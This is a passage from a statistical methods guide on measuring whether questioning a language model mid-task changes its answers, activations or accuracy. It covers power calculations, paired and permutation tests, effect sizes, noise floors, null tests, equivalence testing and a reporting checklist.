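where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Detecting 3 points in the example takes about 4,440 items with one run per branch, 520 with ten runs, 130 with a hundred, and 87 if the experimenter can read the probabilities exactly. Miller gives the same formula for two models, but the worked example contains a slip. It calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect 3 points, using a variance of 1/9 between questions. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730.

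Clustering increases only the first term. If each cluster has m items whose true effects have a correlation of r_c, clustering multiplies τ² by 1 + (m − 1)r_c. Suppose the 500 items are five forks from each of 100 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.5. The first term triples, but the detectable effect rises only from 3.1 to 3.5 points, because most of the variance still comes from resampling noise. With exact probabilities, which have no resampling noise, the detectable effect would rise by 73%.

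The experimenter can estimate τ² from a pilot, but the spread of the observed effects overstates it. With ten runs per branch, the observed effects in the example would have an SD of about 24 points, and even if every item had the same true effect the SD would be 22. A corrected estimate subtracts the sampling noise:

τ² ≈ Var(dᵢ) − average of [qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) + uᵢ(1 − uᵢ)]/(K − 1)

where qᵢ and uᵢ are the observed shares. When Wang estimated data noise from five answers per question without such a correction, the typical error was about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. If the corrected estimate comes out negative, the pilot was too small to distinguish τ² from zero.

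### Finding which items changed

A design that measures the average effect well can be almost useless for identifying which items changed. With 500 items and ten runs of each item per branch, the experimenter can detect an average change of 3.1 points, but the standard error of the change on any one item is 22 points. Detecting a 10-point change on one item takes about 390 runs per branch. Doing this for all 500 items would take 195,000 runs per branch instead of 5,000. Even then, if no item had changed, about 25 would appear to have changed at the 5% level.

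Chance tends to inflate the largest observed effects. In the example, true differences between items account for only one-sixth of the variance in observed effects, so an item whose observed effect is 30 points from the average probably has a true effect only about 5 points from it. An approach that takes less compute is to use the first set of runs to choose a few promising items, then estimate their effects from several hundred new runs. The new estimates avoid this selection bias if the experimenter leaves out the runs used to choose the items.

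### Choosing a test

For most branch comparisons, a paired t-test on the item differences is enough. It needs independent items, preferably 30 or more, and no small group of items that dominates the average.

A sign-flip permutation test suits smaller or more irregular samples. Like the permutation test across layers and probes, it swaps the labels Q and U on randomly chosen items, which reverses the signs of their differences. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library that runs this test and tries every combination of signs when there are 12 items or fewer. With five items, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.0625, so a test at the 5% level needs at least six. If the items are clustered, all the signs in a cluster must flip together. The test can mislead if the average effect is zero but the differences are lopsided, for example when a few large falls offset many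 small rises.

When items form clusters, a cluster bootstrap gives a confidence interval. The experimenter repeatedly resamples whole clusters, as Martorell and Bianchi did with topics, and recomputes the average effect. The method also works for statistics without a simple standard error, such as the median effect. It does not remove the noise floor from KL or total variation distance, and it needs a reasonable number of clusters for the same reason the clustered formula does.

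A mixed-effects model is useful when the numbers of runs are uneven, or when the data have two overlapping groupings, such as items and wordings of the question. For a yes-or-no outcome y, a basic version is

log-odds of y = 1 on item i: α + aᵢ + (β + bᵢ)x

where x is 1 in Q and 0 in U. The term aᵢ allows items to differ in difficulty, β is the typical questioning effect, and bᵢ allows the effect to differ between items. Leaving out bᵢ repeats the mistake of treating runs as items and makes the standard error of β too small. Clusters and wordings need similar terms of their own. Because β is in log-odds, the experimenter should also convert the result into an average change in probability.

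McNemar's test is the usual choice when each branch has one run per item, scored as correct or incorrect. It is almost the same as the paired t-test. In the earlier example with 30 losses and 18 gains, McNemar's test gives z = −1.73, and dividing the average difference by its paired standard error gives −1.74. McNemar's test doesn't apply to averages over several runs.

Testing all four outcomes on the same branches gives four chances of a false positive. The simplest solution is to name one main outcome in advance. Otherwise, the experimenter can use Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, only the first is significant, because 0.020 exceeds 0.05/3. The value of m must include comparisons that the experimenter ran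 but does not report. When Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

### Rules for each measure

These rules assume 80% power, a two-sided test at the 5% level and independent items. Here s is the standard deviation of the item-level values after averaging over any resamples, and v is p_Q(1 − p_Q) + p_U(1 − p_U). δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, in the units of the measure, and D is the share of discordant pairs.

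| Measure | Unit | Sources of noise | Test | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer distribution on one item | Resample | Sampling | Permutation test | 7.84v/δ² runs per branch, for one answer named in advance |
| Average change in an answer's probability | Item | Sampling; differences between items | Paired t-test or sign-flip test | 7.84(τ² + v/K)/δ² items |
| Log-odds shift on fixed text | Item | Differences between items; numerical noise | Paired t-test, with a bootstrap check for extreme items | 7.84s²/δ² items |
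| KL beyond that of a second control branch | Item | Differences between items and control exchanges; sampling, if estimated from counts | Paired t-test or sign-flip test on the excess | 7.84s²/δ² items |
| Change in probe score on fixed text | Item, or topic if items share one | Differences between items; numerical noise | Paired t-test, or a sign-flip test across all layers and probes | 7.84s²/δ² items |
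| Accuracy, one run per branch | Item | Sampling; differences between items | McNemar's test | 7.84(D − δ²)/δ² items |
| Accuracy, several runs per branch | Item | Sampling; differences between items | Paired t-test or sign-flip test | 7.84(τ² + v/K)/δ² items |

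## Effect sizes, null tests and claims of no effect

A p-value does not show how large a questioning effect is or whether it is too small to matter. To support either claim, the experimenter needs an effect size in a unit readers can interpret, an interval around it, and evidence of what size of effect the experiment could have detected.

### What to report for each measure

The table uses the invented examples from earlier sections, plus an invented activation shift measured on 56 items. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

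| Measure | Effect size | Example | What to give with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer distribution | Change in a named answer, in percentage points; total variation distance | A: −12 points (−26 to +2); distance 0.12 | The distance expected by chance, here 0.08 |
| Next-token probabilities | Log-odds shift | −0.49 for one item | Both probabilities, 0.60 in U and 0.48 in Q |
| Activations | Change in probe score, in SD | +0.50 SD of U's scores across items (0.15 to 0.85) | Which SD it is, and the raw change |
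| Task accuracy | Net change, in percentage points | −2.4 points (−5.1 to +0.3) | Share of U's right answers lost, 8.6% (6.1% to 12.0%), and of its wrong answers repaired, 12.0% (7.7% to 18.2%) |

The log-odds example has no interval because it comes from one item on fixed text, but an average over items needs an interval. The intervals for the two flip rates use Wilson's method, which suits small percentages and is available in the library that Chandrahas describes.

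Flip rates also need to be compared with the flip rate between two runs of U. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. The two runs had different outcomes on 9 of them, or 22%. If two runs of U disagreed that often in the 500-task example, the 48 discordant pairs (9.6%) would not be evidence that questioning had changed anything.

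Some researchers convert changes in proportions to Cohen's h. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which tests whether models can control their own activations, defines it as

h = 2 arcsin √q − 2 arcsin √u

where q and u are the two proportions. The standard error of h depends only on the number of runs, which makes it convenient for planning. A fall from 60% to 48% gives an h of −0.24, and a fall from 99.9% to 99.5% gives −0.08. Few readers could say what either number means in practice, so h should accompany the percentages, not replace them.

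### Why standardized effects are not interchangeable

Probe scores have no natural unit, so researchers usually divide the change by a standard deviation. In *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020) distinguish two ways to do this. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores shows how large the change is compared with ordinary differences between items. Dividing by the standard deviation of the paired differences gives d_z, which shows how consistent the change is.

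If the scores have the same SD, σ, in both branches, and r is the correlation between an item's two scores, then

SD of the differences = σ √(2(1 − r))

If questioning raises a probe score by 0.5 SD, d_z is 0.50 when the paired scores correlate at 0.50, but only 0.38 when they correlate at 0.12. Martorell and Bianchi found a median correlation of 0.50 between consecutive readings without a question and 0.12 across a question about the model's state. Reaching 80% power takes 7.84/d_z² items, or about 32 in the first case and 56 in the second. If the differences are normally distributed, the same average shift raises the score on 69% of items in the first case and 65% in the second.

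Effect sizes computed with different standard deviations differ more when the two sets of scores have unequal spreads. If we treat Martorell and Bianchi's medians as if they came from one probe, their displacement of 3.1 SD of the Next scores would be 15.5 SD of the less varied Post scores, 4.3 SD if the SD is calculated from the average of the two variances, and 3.1 as d_z.

For outcomes based on sampled answers, d_z also depends on how many times each item is run in each branch. In the earlier budget example, the true effects had an SD of 10 points and the answer probabilities were near 0.5. An average effect of 3 points would give a d_z of 0.04 with one run per branch, 0.12 with ten, and 0.30 with exact probabilities. One paper could therefore report a much larger d_z than another only because it ran each item more often.

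Language models can also answer so uniformly that standardized effects become very large. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a Cohen's d of 10.98 when worked examples raised a Llama model's score from 0.525 to 0.866. The gain was large, but d was also inflated because the model failed in nearly the same way every time without examples, which made the SD in the denominator close to zero. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) found SDs from 0.189 to 0.397 on a five-point personality scale, depending on the model and language. A difference of 0.2 points would be about 1.1 SD with the smallest of these SDs and 0.5 SD with the largest.

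Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, notes that authors write "Cohen's d" for several of these calculations and uses subscripts to tell them apart. A report of a branch comparison should state the denominator, use the same one for every comparison, and include the raw change. The estimate is also biased slightly upward when there are few items, and with ten items the usual correction multiplies it by 0.91.

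### Averages that are positive without an effect

An experimenter who suspects that questioning raises some items and lowers others may average the absolute changes so that they don't cancel. This average is above zero even if questioning has no effect. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 in both branches and each branch is run ten times, chance alone makes its share differ between branches by about 18 points on average. Adding items does not lower this figure, just as it does not lower KL's noise floor.

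Subtracting the 18 points afterwards does not recover the true average. Suppose questioning changes every item by exactly 10 points, up or down. Because the noise is much larger than the effect, the average absolute change rises only from about 18 to about 20 points, and subtraction leaves about 2 points instead of 10.

Squared changes don't have this problem, because the sampling noise can be subtracted as it was for τ². In the same example, the average squared change is about 600, of which noise contributes 500. Subtracting the noise leaves 100, whose square root is the correct 10 points.

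When the branches are similar, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between them, so subtracting its noise floor is reasonable. In the running example, this leaves an excess of roughly zero. Some items will have a negative excess, and the experimenter should keep those values because replacing them with zero would restore the bias. Total variation distance grows more like the absolute difference, so it is better to show the observed value beside the value expected by chance than to subtract one from the other.

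If the experimenter estimates the floor from a second set of runs of U, that set must be as large as the first. Splitting 100 runs of U into two halves would estimate the floor for 50 runs per branch, which is twice the floor for 100.

### Null tests and positive controls

A null test runs the whole comparison where the true difference is zero, and a positive control runs it where the experimenter knows there is a difference. Kaplan applied both to language models, first in the study of techniques that make models cheaper to run and then in the study of harmful fine-tuning.

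In the first study, another model acted as judge and rated responses from 1 to 7. Over 220 prompts, the average ratings of two sets of responses from the unmodified model differed by −0.05 points (95% interval −0.18 to +0.08). Even a badly biased judge should give an average difference of zero, because it applies the same bias to both sets. The null test therefore measures noise and can expose mistakes in the analysis, but it can't show that the judge rates responses well.

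Kaplan's second null test also checked the experimental code. In speculative decoding, a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the standard acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same distribution as the full model's alone, apart from rounding. Any difference in quality must come from chance, rounding or a fault in the code, and the test exposed two faults during development. The equivalent in a branch comparison is to insert the question and reply, delete both, and continue as usual. A consistent difference between Q and U would point to a fault in the code that forks, runs or scores them.

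Passing one null test is weak evidence that a procedure is sound. A procedure that produced false positives 20% of the time would still pass four times out of five. In the fine-tuning study, Kaplan ran 40 null comparisons on one set of questions. The paired samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected at the 5% level. Even that result is compatible with an underlying false-positive rate as high as 17%.

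Simulation can provide thousands of null tests without running a model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* simulated its main statistics before taking any measurements, once with no effect and once with an effect of known size. But simulation leaves out server problems. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, and a null test on a single instance would have missed this variation.

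An outcome that never changes passes every null test, so the experimenter also needs a positive control. Kaplan used two ways of skipping the model's later layers, which had lowered ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier measurements and lowered them by 1.07 and 1.67 points in the new experiment. The direction and order were as predicted, but the losses were considerably larger. Kaplan attributes this to random sampling and the addition of harder problems. A control's known effect may therefore be only approximate under new conditions.

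For a branch comparison, the control could be a hint that a professor favours answer B, like the one Macar used. Its effect should be about as small as the one the experimenter hopes to detect, since a test that detects a 30-point shift may still miss a 3-point shift. The experimenter can reduce the effect by including the hint in only some runs. If the hint raises the share of B answers by 30 points, including it in a random 10% of runs creates a known effect of 3 points.

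For comparisons that found little or no change, Kaplan also reports the smallest effect detectable at 80% power. In the 500-task example, with a standard error of 1.38 points, this is 3.9 points, rising to 4.5 points for 90% power.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

An experiment can show that an effect is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for this purpose. The experimenter first chooses an upper and a lower margin, the largest positive and negative effects that would be negligible. One test then checks whether the data rule out an effect above the upper margin, and a second checks whether they rule out an effect below the lower margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the effect is equivalent to zero for practical purposes. This happens exactly when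 the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) lists the four possible results of running an equivalence test alongside an ordinary test for a difference. Kaplan's study of cheaper models contains an example of each. Its equivalence margin was 0.3 rating points, set before the main run.

| Comparison with the unmodified model | Change in rating (95% interval) | Different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.3? |
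|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen compressed to 4 bits, all prompts | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | No | Yes |
| Qwen compressed to 3 bits, all prompts | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | Yes | No |
| Llama with standard speculative decoding, all prompts | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen compressed to 4 bits, hard problems only | +0.24 (−0.12 to +0.59) | No | No |

The last row is inconclusive, and so is the 500-task example. Suppose the experimenter decided beforehand that a change of up to 3 points in either direction would be negligible. The observed change is −2.4 points, with a 90% interval from −4.7 to −0.1. The data rule out a gain of 3 points but not a loss of 3 points (one-sided p = 0.33), so they do not show equivalence. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level does not show a difference either, because it corresponds to the 95% interval, from −5.1 to +0.3, which includes zero even though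 the 90% interval does not.

The same data would have passed with a margin of 5 points. An experimenter who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose the conclusion. If nobody set a margin in advance, the experimenter can still report the largest effect consistent with the data, which here is 4.7 points in either direction. Kaplan reported such bounds in the fine-tuning study and stated that the reference margins had not been fixed before the measurements.

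The experiment was also too small for its margin. If questioning truly had no effect on average accuracy and 9.6% of pairs were discordant, 500 tasks would show equivalence within 3 points only about 40% of the time. Adapting Lakens's formula to discordant pairs, 80% power requires

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × D / margin²

tasks, where D is the share of discordant pairs. That is about 910 tasks for a margin of 3 points and four times as many for 1.5 points. The formula assumes a true effect of zero. If questioning really lowered accuracy by 1 point, the experimenter would need about 1,480 tasks to show that the loss was smaller than 3.

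The margin should be based on the decision that depends on the result. If an evaluator would act differently after a 3-point change in a test score, the margin has to be below 3 points. When theory and practice offer no guidance, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This is a poor substitute in branch comparisons, because it gives the smallest experiments the widest margins.

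To claim that questioning leaves individual answers unchanged, a study needs to show equivalent average accuracy and set an upper limit on either the excess KL or how much more often Q and U disagree than two runs of U do. A single one-sided test is enough for this limit because only an increase matters.

### Several outcomes

Testing four unrelated outcomes at the 5% level without correction gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive. To reduce this risk, an experimenter can name one primary outcome in advance and test it at the full 5% level. If it is significant, the experimenter tests the others with Holm's correction. If it isn't, the other results are exploratory.

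Testing the primary outcome first can change which outcomes pass. With the earlier p-values of 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, only the first passed Holm's correction. If the outcome with p = 0.020 had been the primary one, it would have passed at 0.05. The outcome with p = 0.011 would then have passed at 0.05/3, and the one with p = 0.040 would have failed at 0.05/2. Choosing the primary outcome after seeing the p-values would remove the protection against false positives.

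Combining all outcomes into one score avoids multiple tests but can hide a real change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour after harmful fine-tuning. The overall score showed no detectable change, but the rate at which the model declined resources it did not need fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions for that behaviour, the estimated fall shrank to 12 points, as often happens when researchers pick an outcome because it stood out.

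To claim that questioning has a negligible effect on all four outcomes, the experimenter must show equivalence for each one. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because each additional test makes the claim harder to establish.

### Testing the question against the control exchange

A claim that the subject of the question matters requires a direct comparison between Q and the branch with the control exchange. It is not enough to show that only one of them differs significantly from an empty U. Suppose accuracy is 4.0 points lower in Q than in the empty U (p = 0.03) and 2.5 points lower after the control exchange (p = 0.16). If the standard error is 1.8 points for every comparison, the difference between Q and the control branch is −1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to +2.0. This is not good evidence that asking about reasoning lowered accuracy more than the control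 exchange did.

The empty branch cancels out of this comparison, so an experimenter interested only in the effect of the question's subject can use the whole budget for Q and the control branch. If the effects are in SD units, both must be divided by the same SD. Otherwise, two equal shifts could appear to differ because the scores in one branch were less spread out.

A control can have effects of its own. Kaplan tried replacing the model's reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers that followed were about the trip. Kaplan discarded that version and settled on dots and a repeated sentence as filler. A control exchange that distracts the model could likewise hide an effect of questioning or create a false one. Running two different control exchanges helps to reveal such distortions.

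### Reporting checklist

Miller recommends giving the paired difference with its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. For the 500-task example, these are −2.4 points, 1.4 points, −5.1 to +0.3, and 0.78. A complete report of a branch comparison should also cover the following:

- The exact wording of the question and control exchange, their lengths in tokens, and whether the model's reply stayed in the context.
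- The model version, temperature, reasoning setting and token limit.
- The number of items, clusters, and runs per item, with the number of unfinished or unreadable runs in each branch.
- The primary outcome, equivalence margin, smoothing constant, probe layer and exclusion rules, with a note of any that the experimenter chose after seeing the results.
- Each branch's own result, followed by Q minus U in raw units with a 95% interval.
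- The denominator of every standardized effect.
- Both flip rates, with the same rates for two runs of U.
- The noise floor for every KL, total variation distance or average absolute change, and how the experimenter estimated it.
- The results of the null tests and positive control, and the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect.
- For any claim of no effect, the 90% interval and the margin.
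- The direct difference between Q and the control branch.
- Every outcome and comparison tested, including the non-significant ones, and the correction used.
- The item-level results and, where possible, the full responses. Chandrahas had to use a less powerful unpaired test on published scores because the item-level results were not public, and Kaplan's stored replies made it possible to apply a second scoring method later.
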